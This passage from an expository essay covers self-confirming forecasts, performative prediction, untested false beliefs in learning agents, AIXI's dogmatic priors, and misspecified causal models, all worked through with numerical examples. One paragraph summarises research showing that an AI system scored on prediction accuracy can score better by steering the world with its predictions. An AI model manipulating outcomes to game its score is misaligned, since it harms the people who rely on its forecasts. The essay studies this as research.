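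Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the error function and the data both respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

Perdomo's 2025 paper contains an extreme case. An event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it if the forecast is higher, so no single forecast matches the probability. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25, which is about the largest any forecast can have here. Announcing 0 or 1 every time would reduce the error to 0.01.

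Stability is also weaker than self-confirmation. A stable model only has to fit better than the other candidates, and every candidate may fit badly. The two properties are equivalent when the candidates include every possible forecast and the true probabilities give the lowest expected error.

### Whether a learner gets there

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Pavlovic and Pavlovic write that bots and other automated learners are likely to converge to testable but unfalsifiable theories. The existence proof does not support this, since it contains no learning procedure. Work on performative prediction does include learning procedures, and its results depend on which one the learner uses.

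The simplest procedure is repeated retraining, in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced. For the newspaper, this means printing last week's actual probability as this week's forecast. (Assume that it can measure that probability exactly.) Starting from 0.3, the three reactions lead to very different histories:

| Reaction | Successive forecasts | Long run |
|---|---|---|
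| Gradual | 0.3, 0.38, 0.428, 0.457, … | approaches 0.5 |
| Tipping | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, … | stays at 0.1 |
| Rescue | 0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, … | never settles |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. First, the error must curve upwards around its minimum by at least some amount γ, which keeps the best fit well defined. Second, the slope of the error must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data. Third, a one-unit change in the model must shift the data by at most ε, where ε is smaller than γ/β. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

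With squared error and a single probability, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that f(r) changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of any change in r. The gradual reaction meets this condition because f(r) changes by 0.6 times the change in r. Continuity alone does not guarantee that repeated forecasts settle. If f(r) = 1 − r, there is a fixed point at 0.5, as the 1954 argument guarantees, but a newspaper that starts by printing 0.3 will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

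Later researchers have extended the convergence results to other settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses retraining to find stable classifiers when the data depend on a network's predictions and not directly on its internal settings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining a generative model partly on its own outputs converges if the share of generated data is small enough. This result is relevant to Pavlovic's worry about machines that accidentally learn from themselves, though a stable model need not be false.

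Perdomo has the best answer so far to the objection that learners may be unable to find self-confirming predictions even if they exist. He proves that a learner can find forecasts that pass a chosen set of statistical tests, however abruptly people react to them. The proof assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts may affect the outcomes but not the features the learner bases them on.

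One procedure he uses, due to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, has the learner add up its past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each number p it might announce, weighting each error by how closely that past case and forecast resemble today's case and p. If the sum is positive or zero at p = 1, the learner announces 1. Otherwise, if the sum is negative or zero at p = 0, it announces 0. In all other cases, it announces a p at which the sum is zero, so that the errors on similar cases and forecasts cancel out. Such a p exists because the learner chose weights that make the sum change continuously with p, even if people's reactions jump. After n rounds, the learner draws one of its n past forecasting rules at random whenever it needs a forecast. Its remaining error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

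The same idea applies to the rescue reaction. If the newspaper tosses a coin each week to decide whether to print 0.499 or 0.5, the government sends tankers in half of the weeks, and shortages occur in half of the weeks. The average forecast is almost exactly right, and the forecasts pass every test that treats 0.499 and 0.5 as nearly the same number. But a reader who sorts the weeks by forecast will find shortages in 90% of the 0.499 weeks and 10% of the 0.5 weeks. The forecasts pass because the tests are coarse, and Axiom II also allows forecasts to pass this way.

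A learner may not aim for a fixed point at all. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers an AI system that is scored on the accuracy of its predictions and can influence the world by making them. As in the coin example, a system that takes this influence into account can score better by steering the world. A stop gradient makes the system ignore its influence during training, so it only adjusts its predictions to fit the world. As the title indicates, this leads it to fixed points. Self-confirming predictions are thus more typical of a learner that ignores its influence than of one that exploits it.

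If there are several fixed points, as in the tipping reaction, the Pavlovics' theorem does not determine which one a learner will reach. The newspaper that started at 0.3 ended at 0.1, but it would have ended at 0.9 if it had started at 0.6. Palacio-Vera relates this difference to two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. A group with many hermits has a single stable outcome, and the forecaster's main difficulty is working out what it is. When almost everyone is a tracker, expectations fulfil themselves, and the main difficulty is getting people to believe the forecast.

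The existence of several fixed points is consistent with the Pavlovics' claim, which is only that at least one exists. If there are several, the evidence alone cannot have determined which one a community came to believe, but this does not make any of the resulting forecasts false.

### True predictions and false causes

The largest gap in the argument is that a self-confirming model need not be false. When a process runs with Γ in use, Γ's predictions about it are right. If models have no effect on the process, as with a falling stone, then Γ is simply a good theory of falling stones. To call self-confirmation self-deception, the Pavlovics need a further premise about how people understand Γ. This objection follows from the definitions and does not come from a published critique.

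The tipping reaction shows what the premise might be. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.9 every week and the stations run dry in nine weeks out of ten, so the forecast is correct. The editor, whose model leaves out the newspaper's own influence, concludes that the town has an unreliable petrol supply and that the stations would run dry just as often if the newspaper printed nothing alarming. This explanation is false, because with a forecast of 0.1 the stations would have run dry in only one week out of ten.

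The editor believes that P(shortage | do(r = 0.1)) is 0.9, but it is 0.1. The editor's model and the true model make the same prediction for do(r = 0.9), the only intervention the newspaper ever carries out. The two models are therefore equivalent relative to the newspaper's policy, and no number of further weeks at r = 0.9 will distinguish them.

A defender of the Pavlovics could reply that Γ encourages this mistake. In the theorem, the process takes both the ordinary cause a and the model in use as inputs, but Γ predicts effects from a alone. Anyone who takes Γ to be a complete account of what causes the outcome will overlook Γ's own influence, and the data that Γ helps to produce will not reveal the error.

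But the same axioms also provide a model that includes this influence. The process q has two causes, the model in use and a, so by Axiom II there is a model Q such that

⟦Q⟧(ω, a) ≈ q(ω, a) for every model ω.

For the newspaper, Q would predict a 10% chance of a shortage after any forecast below 0.5 and a 90% chance after any other. Q covers forecasts that nobody has printed, and it treats the newspaper as one cause among others. If the axioms hold, there is an accurate model of how beliefs affect the process alongside every self-confirming one, so the theorem cannot establish on its own that causal knowledge is inescapably subjective. This too follows from the axioms, but the Pavlovics do not discuss it.

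Their best answer is to return to the meaning of "≈". If a model only has to match the observations made so far, Q only has to be right about forecasts the newspaper has printed, and the editor's theory of an unreliable supply fits as well as the truth. That answer works, but it changes the source of the error. The editor is now wrong because the newspaper has never printed a low forecast, and that kind of false belief can persist without self-reference. To correct it, the newspaper would have to print a number its editor believes to be false.

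## False beliefs that survive because the agent never tests them

Printing a forecast of 0.1 is the one experiment that could correct the newspaper editor's false belief, but the editor sees no reason to try it. If the editor's model were right, the low forecast would only embarrass the paper and leave drivers with empty tanks.

According to the second of the four positions, most lasting false causal beliefs are off-path errors like this one. Whether such an error survives depends on factors such as how much the agent expects to lose by trying the untried action and how often it gets the chance. This claim is narrower than the Pavlovics' theorem, but it gives some idea of which errors to expect.

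### Acting on a causal belief

In Halpern and colleagues' framework, the world is governed by a fixed causal model M* that the agent doesn't know. She assigns probabilities to several candidate models, each with a full set of structural equations. She also has fallback beliefs, which she adopts if she observes something that all her current candidates rule out. The background variables are redrawn at random each period from a distribution she knows.

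One of the variables is her utility, a number that measures how well things have gone for her. She chooses an action, observes some of the results, and updates her beliefs μ by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the models that made those results more likely. The value of an action a is

V(a, μ) = the expected value of [utility today + δ × the value of the best action tomorrow].

The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and measures her patience. If δ = 0.99, a payoff tomorrow is worth 99% as much as the same payoff today. Tomorrow's best action depends on what she learns today, so this formula already includes the benefits of exploration. An agent who follows it will accept a worse result today if she expects the information to be worth more than what she gives up.

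A steady state is a pair (μ, a) that meets two conditions:

1. Given μ, no available action has a higher value than a.
2. When she takes a and M* determines the results, nothing she can observe changes her current beliefs.

The same action will then be best again tomorrow. The truth matters only to the second condition, and only through the results of a.

The tribe that prays before every dawn is in a steady state. It is certain that the sun needs its prayers, so it expects a utility of 9 from praying and 0 from not praying, and each sunrise leaves its beliefs unchanged. Halpern and colleagues allow the tribe to observe every variable, but it still doesn't discover its mistake because it never sees a morning without prayer. One such morning would correct it, since the tribe would fall back on the true belief if its current one were contradicted.

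The other main example is an anecdote from colonial India, in which a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras and the locals start breeding them. With no bounty, the snake population is 1 and the governor's utility is −2. He expects a bounty to reduce the population to 0 and give him a utility of −1, which is the cost of paying the hunters. But his model leaves out breeding. The population rises to 2 and his utility falls to −5. Since his model cannot explain this, he switches to the true model and withdraws the bounty. He is then in a steady state with correct beliefs.

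The governor was as certain as the tribe, but he learned because his error made an untried action look better than it was, so he tried it. The tribe's error makes an untried action look worse than it is. If the hunters had cost him 3 instead of 1, he would have offered no bounty and would never have found out about the breeding. This suggests that agents who act on their beliefs will tend to correct errors that make an untried action look better than it is, and keep errors that make one look worse.

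### Settling down, and failing to

Halpern and colleagues prove that the agent always ends up in a steady state if chance plays no part and M* is among the models she could come to consider. Without chance, each action has one definite result under each model. Whenever a result changes her beliefs, it permanently rules out at least one model she had considered possible. There are only finitely many models, so her beliefs must eventually stop changing.

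Her final beliefs need not be true. The models she still believes in agree with M* about the action she takes, but they can be wrong about every other action. She has also stopped exploring by then. In a steady state without chance, she takes the action that she expects to give the highest immediate payoff.

Neither result holds in general when chance plays a part. An agent may keep taking a costly action because she thinks it might teach her something, when in fact it never will. She may also never settle on an action at all. Suppose she chooses between left and right each day, and either choice pays 1 or nothing. She considers two models:

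| | Right pays | Left pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% of days | 50% of days |
| Model L | 50% of days | 75% of days |
| Truth | 50% of days | 50% of days |

When she thinks R is more likely than L, she chooses right. Each success multiplies the odds of R against L by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 0.75, so after ten of each the odds are about 6% of what they were. She then switches to left, which also succeeds half the time, and her results there shift the odds back towards R in the same way. She will switch infinitely often. Switching doesn't lower her success rate, since both actions are equally good, but she keeps expecting more successes than she gets.

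The governor had to abandon his model because it ruled out what he saw. Here, both models allow any sequence of successes and failures, so the agent never has to look for a third model. An agent who was certain of R from the start would settle on right immediately. By the definition above, she would be in a steady state, even though she would succeed on 50% of days while predicting 75%. The data would contradict her belief, so it would not be self-confirming. It would survive because she considers no other model, which is closer to the errors that Spiegler studies.

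### How much doubt justifies a test

A tribe that is completely certain will never test its belief, however cheap the test. But suppose it has some doubt, and gives probability p to the sun's rising without prayer. Suppose also that a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual costs 1, which is consistent with the utilities of 9 and 0. We can then work out how large p must be for a test to be worthwhile. (Halpern and colleagues do not do this calculation, but it follows from their formula.)

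If the belief is false, one skipped ritual reveals this, and the tribe saves 1 today and 1 on every later day. The discounted total is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 when δ = 0.99. If the belief is true, the tribe loses 9 on one dark day and then goes back to praying. It should therefore test if

p/(1 − δ) > 9(1 − p), or equivalently p > 9(1 − δ)/(10 − 9δ).

For δ = 0.99, the threshold is 9/109, or about 8%. A tribe with a doubt of 10% will skip prayer one morning and learn the truth. A tribe with a doubt of 5% will pray. Both models predict a sunrise after prayer, so its doubt will stay at exactly 5% and it will keep praying every day.

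The threshold is very different if the tribe has few chances to use what it learns, for example because the ritual is due on only one day in 1,000, chosen at random. It also changes greatly if the tribe thinks the sun would never return after a missed ritual. The table shows how much doubt the tribe needs in each case before it tests its belief.

| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
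| Daily ritual, one dark day if missed | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| Ritual due one day in 1,000, one dark day if missed | 90% | 89% | 82% |
| Daily ritual, endless darkness if missed | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Patience matters a lot for a tribe with a daily ritual and a one-day penalty, but little if the ritual is rare. If the darkness would be endless, patience doesn't matter, because a more patient tribe gives more weight to both the future savings and the future darkness, in the same proportion.

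This calculation assumes the tribe can imagine the sun rising by itself. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who can't name any alternative to her beliefs but suspects there is one. She gives each action a probability ξ of producing a surprise and puts a rough value v* on whatever the surprise would teach her. She then values each action at a weighted average of v* and the action's ordinary value, with weights ξ and 1 − ξ.

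Suppose the tribe expects no surprises from praying and sets v* at 1,000, the discounted value of sunrises without prayer when δ = 0.99. It will then skip the ritual if ξ is above the same 8%. If it instead sets v* at 900, the value it already gets from praying, it will never skip the ritual. Halpern and colleagues note that unknown possibilities are attractive mainly when the known options are poor.

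### Bandits and adaptive controllers

Economists and engineers found versions of this problem long before anyone described it with structural equations. In the master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1937 remark that an equilibrium may exist only because some people have no chance of learning facts that would change their plans. Pierpaolo Battigalli formally defined the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", and Levine and Fudenberg independently introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993.

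Formenti defines self-confirming equilibrium in terms of feedback, meaning whatever a player sees after a round of the game. A player's feedback confirms her conjecture about the other players if, given her own action, the conjecture predicts the same distribution of feedback as their actual behaviour produces. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's action is best given a conjecture that her feedback confirms. Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, requires each player's conjecture to be correct, so every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. Some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria, and Levine and Fudenberg point out that in these, different players may be wrong in different ways.

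An agent that never tests its false beliefs has been compared to a gambler in the bandit problem, who has to pull the arms of a slot machine to learn which one pays best. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the problem to a seller who has to learn what customers will pay. He showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn the true demand.

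In an invented example, a shop makes 50 pence from every customer at its usual price. At a higher price it would make £1 from each customer who buys, and either 70% or 30% of customers would buy. The owner thinks the two rates are equally likely, so she expects to make 50 pence per customer at either price, and she tries the higher price to learn more. Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/7.

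If she discounts each successive customer by a factor of 0.9, her best plan is to give up on the higher price once refusals outnumber purchases by two. Even if 70% of customers would buy at that price, she will give up with probability (3/7)², or about 18%. With a discount factor of 0.99, her best plan is to wait until refusals outnumber purchases by four, and the probability of wrongly giving up falls to about 3%.

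False beliefs can last even when an agent starts with an open mind and makes no mistake in reasoning. An owner who gives up in this way valued information correctly but had bad luck with her first customers. After she returns to the usual price, she gets no more data about the higher one. With a discount factor of 0.9, she still thinks there is about a 16% chance that the higher price is better, but this isn't enough to justify another trial.

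An adaptive controller steers a machine while estimating how the machine works. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) analysed a controller with a finite list of candidate descriptions of the machine, each paired with a control rule. At each step, the controller chooses the description that makes its observations so far most likely and applies the paired rule. They proved that the estimate converges to a description that correctly predicts the machine's behaviour under its paired rule, though that description may be wrong about how the machine would behave under other rules.

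For example, suppose a pump runs on 90% of days with light servicing and 99% with full servicing. The controller's list contains a true description, which gives these rates, and a false one, which says the pump runs on 90% of days either way. It pairs the true description with full servicing and the false one with light servicing. If the controller starts with the false description, it orders light servicing and sees the pump run on 90% of days. Both descriptions predict this, so it has no reason to change its estimate. If it starts with the true description, it orders full servicing and sees the 99% rate it expected. Unlike Rothschild's seller, this controller places no value on information, so its starting guess can determine what it believes forever.

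### Which superstitions survive patient people

If patient people have more reason to experiment, they should have fewer superstitions. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) asked which superstitions would remain. Their main example is the second law of the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which required a man accused of a crime to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house.

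The law seems to assume that guilty people are more likely to drown than innocent ones. But if people will believe that, it would be much simpler to tell them that lightning strikes criminals, which would require no witnesses or judges. Fudenberg and Levine argue that the belief about lightning would not last. Suppose children grow up thinking that it is very probably true. If they are rational and patient, they will commit a few crimes to see what happens. Most will find that lightning has nothing to do with crime, and will go on committing crimes.

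Young people who try crime under the river law find that it leaves them worse off, because witnesses accuse them and many of the accused drown. Witnesses hold a false belief about what happens to them if they accuse an innocent person. They rarely get a chance to test it because there are few crimes.

To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers that meet the paper's conditions, suppose that half of those who leap into the river drown, whether or not they are guilty. Drowning or execution is a loss of 10, and committing a crime or making a false accusation brings a gain of 2.

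- A criminal whose witness tells the truth can expect 2 − 5 = −3, so it is better to commit no crime.
- A witness who tells the truth can expect −5, because the accused survives half the time.
- A witness who lies can expect 2 − 5 = −3, which is better.
- A witness who believes that the innocent never drown expects a lie to bring 2 − 10 = −8, and so tells the truth.

The river is essential to the scheme. If witnesses faced no ordeal and no punishment, they would know that lying was safe, so they would lie and crime would become worthwhile.

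*Superstition and Rational Learning* generalizes this example. A belief is one step off the path of play if a person can test it by choosing differently at a decision that normal play regularly reaches, as with the belief about lightning. A belief is two steps off if somebody else must do something unusual before anyone can test it, as with the belief about false accusations.

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, new players continually replace old ones in a large population, and each player learns only from the games they have played. No player starts out completely certain. Fudenberg and Levine first let lifetimes become very long, then let players become very patient. In this limit, players stop passing up better actions at decisions that normal play reaches. But false beliefs two steps off the path of normal play can survive, at least in games where everyone sees all earlier moves and each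 player moves at most once.

The proof depends on how often players can use what they learn. Even a patient player won't experiment at a decision if the chance of facing it is small compared with (1 − δ)². For the same reason, the tribe with a ritual due one day in 1,000 needed a doubt of 89% to justify a test.

These beliefs can harm everybody involved. In another of the paper's games, three players move in turn, and each can stop the game or pass. Whoever stops the game gets 1 and the others get nothing, but if all three pass, each gets 2. The third player would pass, but the second wrongly believes the third would stop, and so would stop the game if given the chance. The first player correctly expects this and stops immediately. The second player's mistaken belief lasts because that player almost never gets to move.

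Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply if accusers can create their own opportunities, as a murderer can by blaming someone else for the murder, or if enough crimes happen for other reasons. At any fixed crime rate, sufficiently patient witnesses would try lying, and the superstition would not survive. In the limit, the model predicts no crime, which can't have been true of Babylon. They reply that the model is meant to describe reality when lives are long but finite. In that case, there are some crimes and some false accusations, and a few people learn that they can gain by lying, but too few to change how everyone else behaves.

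The false belief's survival also depends on the assumption that people learn only from their own games. A court that recorded every ordeal, and sometimes found out later who was guilty, could discover the truth by comparing how often guilty and innocent people drowned. Nobody would have to lie as an experiment.

### An ideal learner that never deviates

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a failed experiment does limited harm because the game starts afresh in the next round. An agent that fears permanent consequences has much less reason to experiment. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a fear can determine how even an ideal reasoner acts. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment some initial weight, updates those weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.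 Its hypotheses always include the true environment if that environment is computable.

For any policy π that a computer could follow, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves as the agent would ordinarily expect for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". Their "dogmatic prior" mixes this environment with the agent's ordinary beliefs in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

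While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. If ε = 0.1, the hell environment keeps a weight of 1/1.1, or about 91%. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. Deviating from π then has an expected value of at most about 0.09, because the agent assigns only a 9% chance to avoiding hell. The agent will follow π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

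More data would not help, because all the data come from following π. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but generally not those of the actions it doesn't take. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based, also starts from a prior, a weighting of all computable possibilities. But if the sequence it predicts follows a deterministic computable rule, changing the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly as that policy would.

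Leike and Hutter describe priors like this as unlucky or adversarial, though they also report that attempts to find a natural choice have failed. But a much weaker fear can have the same effect if life is already comfortable. The tribe that feared endless darkness already gets 9 of a possible 10 each day, so it would test its belief only if its doubt was above 90%. It would pray forever even if it gave the darkness just an 11% chance.

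Leike and Hutter suggest giving AIXI another reason to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a model at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that model were true. With ε = 0.1, the agent would pick its ordinary beliefs about one time in eleven. It might then deviate from π and discover that there is no hell, but if there is one, deviating would be disastrous.

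### Better feedback and greater caution

An agent's feedback sometimes contains information about actions it hasn't taken. Formenti compares two versions of a game, one of which gives the players all the feedback that the other does, and possibly more. He proves that every outcome that is self-confirming with the richer feedback is also self-confirming with the poorer feedback, so richer feedback can eliminate self-confirming outcomes but never create new ones.

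Additional feedback helps correct a false belief only if it is relevant to the untried action. The tribe would learn nothing about mornings without prayer from a better view of the horizon. It would learn much more by watching neighbours who sleep late and still see the sun rise. Formenti gives conditions under which all self-confirming outcomes are Nash equilibria. Players must observe their own payoffs, and what they learn about others must not depend on their own actions. They must also not worry that their conjectures are wrong in ways their feedback would reveal.

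We might also expect people who dislike uncertainty to keep more false beliefs, since they have seen the results of familiar actions but not of untried ones. Battigalli and colleagues proved in 2015 that as players become more averse to uncertainty, the set of self-confirming outcomes can grow but not shrink. Their result assumes that players observe their own payoffs and are unsure which of several conjectures is correct. Formenti shows that it need not hold if players also worry that all their conjectures are wrong.

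In his counterexample, a player chooses between H and T. H pays 1 if her opponent plays L and 0 otherwise, while T always pays ½. Her opponent always plays L, and she observes this. But she worries that her conjecture might be wrong, so she considers every possible probability q that her opponent will play L. She values H at the lowest possible value of

q + c(1 − q)²,

where the second term is a penalty for departing from her conjecture that q = 1. A smaller c means that she is more worried about being wrong.

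If c = 1, the lowest value is 0.75, at q = ½, so she prefers H to T. If c = 0.4, the lowest value is 0.4, at q = 0, so she switches to T. The outcome in which she plays H and her opponent plays L is therefore self-confirming when she is less worried (c = 1) but not when she is more worried (c = 0.4). Her worry counts against H, the familiar action, because T gives the same payoff whatever her opponent does. Formenti recovers the expected pattern by assuming that players observe their payoffs and worry only about possibilities that their feedback could not rule out. Players then have less to worry about with a familiar action than with an untried one, because they have already seen what the familiar action pays.

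## Wrong causal structures fitted to data the agent produces

An agent can try every available action and still keep a false causal model if all the models it considers have the same wrong structure. More data will only make its estimates of the wrong quantities more precise. This is the third of the four positions, and Spiegler has done the most to develop it.

### Fitting a graph to data

To fill in the strengths that a causal graph leaves out, the agent takes each variable in turn and looks up how often each of its values occurs for each combination of its direct causes. The fitted model is the product of these frequencies. For a graph R with variables x₁, …, xₙ,

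P_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁ in R) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ in R),

where every P on the right is a frequency in the data. For the chain X→Y→Z, this gives P(x)P(y | x)P(z | y). The agent never looks up how Z varies with X for a fixed value of Y, because according to the chain it doesn't.

Ambuehl and colleagues fit this chain to 16 made-up observations from a collider, X→Y←Z. X and Z are unrelated, and each equals 1 in half of the rows. Y equals 1 in three-quarters of the rows where X or Z is 1, and in a quarter of the rows where both are 0. Someone who fits the chain finds that Y=1 is 25 percentage points more common when X=1 than when X=0, and that Z=1 is 27 points more common when Y=1 than when Y=0. She multiplies the two differences and concludes that X raises the chance of Z=1 by about 7 points. The true effect is zero, and she would reach the same conclusion from 16 million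 rows in the same proportions.

In that example, somebody else produced the table. If the agent's own choices of X produce it, P(z | y) may depend on how often she chooses X=1. Her belief about an action's effect then depends on how often she takes it, so we can't work out her best action without already knowing how often she takes each action.

Spiegler deals with this circularity using personal equilibrium, a pattern of action in which every action the agent takes with positive probability maximises her expected utility under P_R, the distribution she gets by fitting her causal structure to the data that pattern produces. The definition also lets her make rare slips, so that the data include at least a few cases of every action. Spiegler shows that a personal equilibrium always exists, though the agent may have to choose at random.

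### The Dieter's Dilemma

In Spiegler's best-known example, a person mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause. Spiegler (2017) gives the example numbers in the lecture slides *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*. On any day the person has the disease with probability 1/2, whatever she does. The symptom, an abnormal level of some chemical in her blood, appears only if she has the disease and has not taken a dietary supplement. A healthy day is worth 1 to her, the supplement costs k, and she doesn't care about the symptom itself.

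The true structure is Supplement→Symptom←Disease, and she believes Supplement→Symptom→Disease. Suppose she takes the supplement on a share α of days, chosen at random. She fits her chain in two steps:

1. Without the supplement, she has the symptom half the time. With it, she never does.
2. When she has the symptom, she always has the disease. Symptom-free days include all the healthy days (a share 1/2 of the total) and the days when she was ill but took the supplement (a share α/2). The disease is therefore present on α/(1 + α) of symptom-free days.

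According to her fitted model, the chance of disease is α/(1 + α) with the supplement and ½ × 1 + ½ × α/(1 + α) without it. The difference between them is the supplement's perceived benefit:

1/(2(1 + α)).

If she rarely takes the supplement, it seems to reduce her risk by 50 percentage points. If she nearly always takes it, the reduction seems to be only 25 points, because she is then ill on many symptom-free days, which makes the symptom look less important.

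Suppose the supplement costs 1/3. At α = 0 the perceived benefit of 1/2 exceeds the cost, so she starts taking it. At α = 1 the perceived benefit of 1/4 is below the cost, so she cuts down. The perceived benefit equals the cost when 2(1 + α) = 3, which gives α = 1/2. In the only personal equilibrium, she takes the supplement on half of all days and believes it is worth exactly what it costs. It does nothing for the disease, so she wastes an average of 1/6 a day.

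If the supplement's cost k is between 1/4 and 1/2, she takes it on a fraction (1 − 2k)/(2k) of days. If it costs less, she takes it every day apart from slips, and if it costs more, she never buys it.

The same mistake can make an agent avoid something good. In an example from Spiegler's 2014 draft, a government chooses between austerity and expansion. Growth is high half the time under either policy, and public debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. The government values both growth and the social programmes that expansion pays for, so it should always choose expansion. But it believes that debt causes low growth, when low growth contributes to debt. The arithmetic is the same as in the dieter example, with austerity as the supplement, debt as the symptom and low growth as the disease. If the programmes are worth a third as much as high growth, the government chooses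 austerity half the time, giving up the programmes for no benefit.

### The comparison she never makes

Unlike the praying tribe, the dieter has tried both of her options. She takes the supplement on some days and not on others, and her choice has nothing to do with whether she is ill. In effect, she is running a randomised experiment on herself. In 100 days of records at α = 1/2, the typical numbers are:

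| | Symptom, ill | Symptom, healthy | No symptom, ill | No symptom, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement (50 days) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| No supplement (50 days) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Her chain implies that once we know whether she has the symptom, the supplement is irrelevant to whether she is ill. The table contradicts this, because on symptom-free days she is ill half the time if she took the supplement and never if she didn't. She could also count all the days she was ill, which would give 25 of the 50 days with the supplement and 25 of the 50 without it, whereas her fitted model predicts about 17 and 33.

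Her model isn't self-confirming by the strict definition, because some of its predictions conflict with her data. More experiments wouldn't help her, since her data already contain the answer.

Her model does correctly predict her overall rate of illness, which she might well check. It predicts illness on a third of supplement days and two-thirds of the others, which averages to half of all days, the actual rate. The match holds for any α, so her model will always pass this check.

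Spiegler (2016), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, acknowledges that an agent who tested her model against past data would refute it, and assumes that she runs no such test. The 2017 slides give two reasons why she doesn't make the other comparisons. People with a causal model notice some correlations and not others, so someone who believes in the chain looks at supplement and symptom, and at symptom and disease. Data on the disease itself may also be hard to get, in which case the symptom serves as a substitute.

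Her error is much more excusable when she lacks the data to detect it. Suppose she relies on two published tables, one relating the supplement to the chemical and the other the chemical to the disease. A chain can fit any such pair of tables exactly, so nothing she has seen contradicts her model, which now meets the strict definition of self-confirming. To find her mistake, she would need data on all three variables for the same people.

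Spiegler provides a foundation for the theory by considering an agent who has a large dataset with missing values and fills the gaps by naive extrapolation. Under a condition on which variables appear together in the data, the agent ends up with the same beliefs he would have reached by fitting a causal graph, even if he never had one in mind.

### The closest of the wrong models

A causal graph is only one way to restrict the models that an agent considers. To describe wrong models in general, we need a measure of how badly a model fits. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. It is the logarithm of an observation's true probability divided by the probability the model gives it, averaged over the observations that the world produces. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are all correct, and otherwise it measures how fast evidence against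 the model builds up.

For the dieter at α = 1/2, the divergence is about 0.13 a day, so each day's record multiplies the odds in favour of the true structure by about 1.14 on average. Over the 100 days in the table, the odds grow by a factor of about 480,000. This has no effect on her because she never considers the true structure.

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk studied Bayesian learners whose candidate models are all wrong. He showed that if the observations are independent draws from a fixed process, Bayes' rule eventually puts all the weight on the candidate or candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth.

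An agent that acts can change which candidate is the best. Suppose a gardener waters her seedlings either lightly or heavily, at no cost, and considers only two models of how many will survive:

| | Light watering | Heavy watering |
|---|---|---|
| "Hardy" model | 60% | 50% |
| "Thirsty" model | 30% | 80% |
| Truth | 50% | 70% |

If she waters lightly, half her seedlings survive. This is closer to the hardy model's 60% than to the thirsty model's 30%, so she comes to believe the hardy model, under which light watering is best. If she waters heavily, 70% survive, which better fits the thirsty model, under which heavy watering is best. Either habit can therefore last forever, though heavy watering saves more seedlings.

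Each habit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept introduced by Esponda and Pouzo (2016). The agent's action must be the best one given her beliefs, and she may give weight only to the candidate models that come closest to the truth on the data her action produces. A self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs to match those data exactly, but a Berk–Nash equilibrium only requires them to match better than the alternatives. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that personal equilibrium is a special case in which the candidates are all the models with a given causal graph. Fitting the graph to the observed frequencies selects the closest of these models.

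The light-watering gardener's mistake can persist even after she tries heavy watering, unlike an ordinary off-path error. Suppose she waters half of her seedlings heavily and looks for the model that best explains the whole record. Survival is 70% with heavy watering and 50% with light, but the hardy model still fits better, with an average divergence of 0.051 against 0.058 for the thirsty model. She therefore goes back to watering everything lightly. The thirsty model would fit better only if she watered more than about 55% of her seedlings heavily. She would do better by comparing the two survival rates directly than by using Bayesian inference to choose between these models.

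### When a wrong structure does no harm

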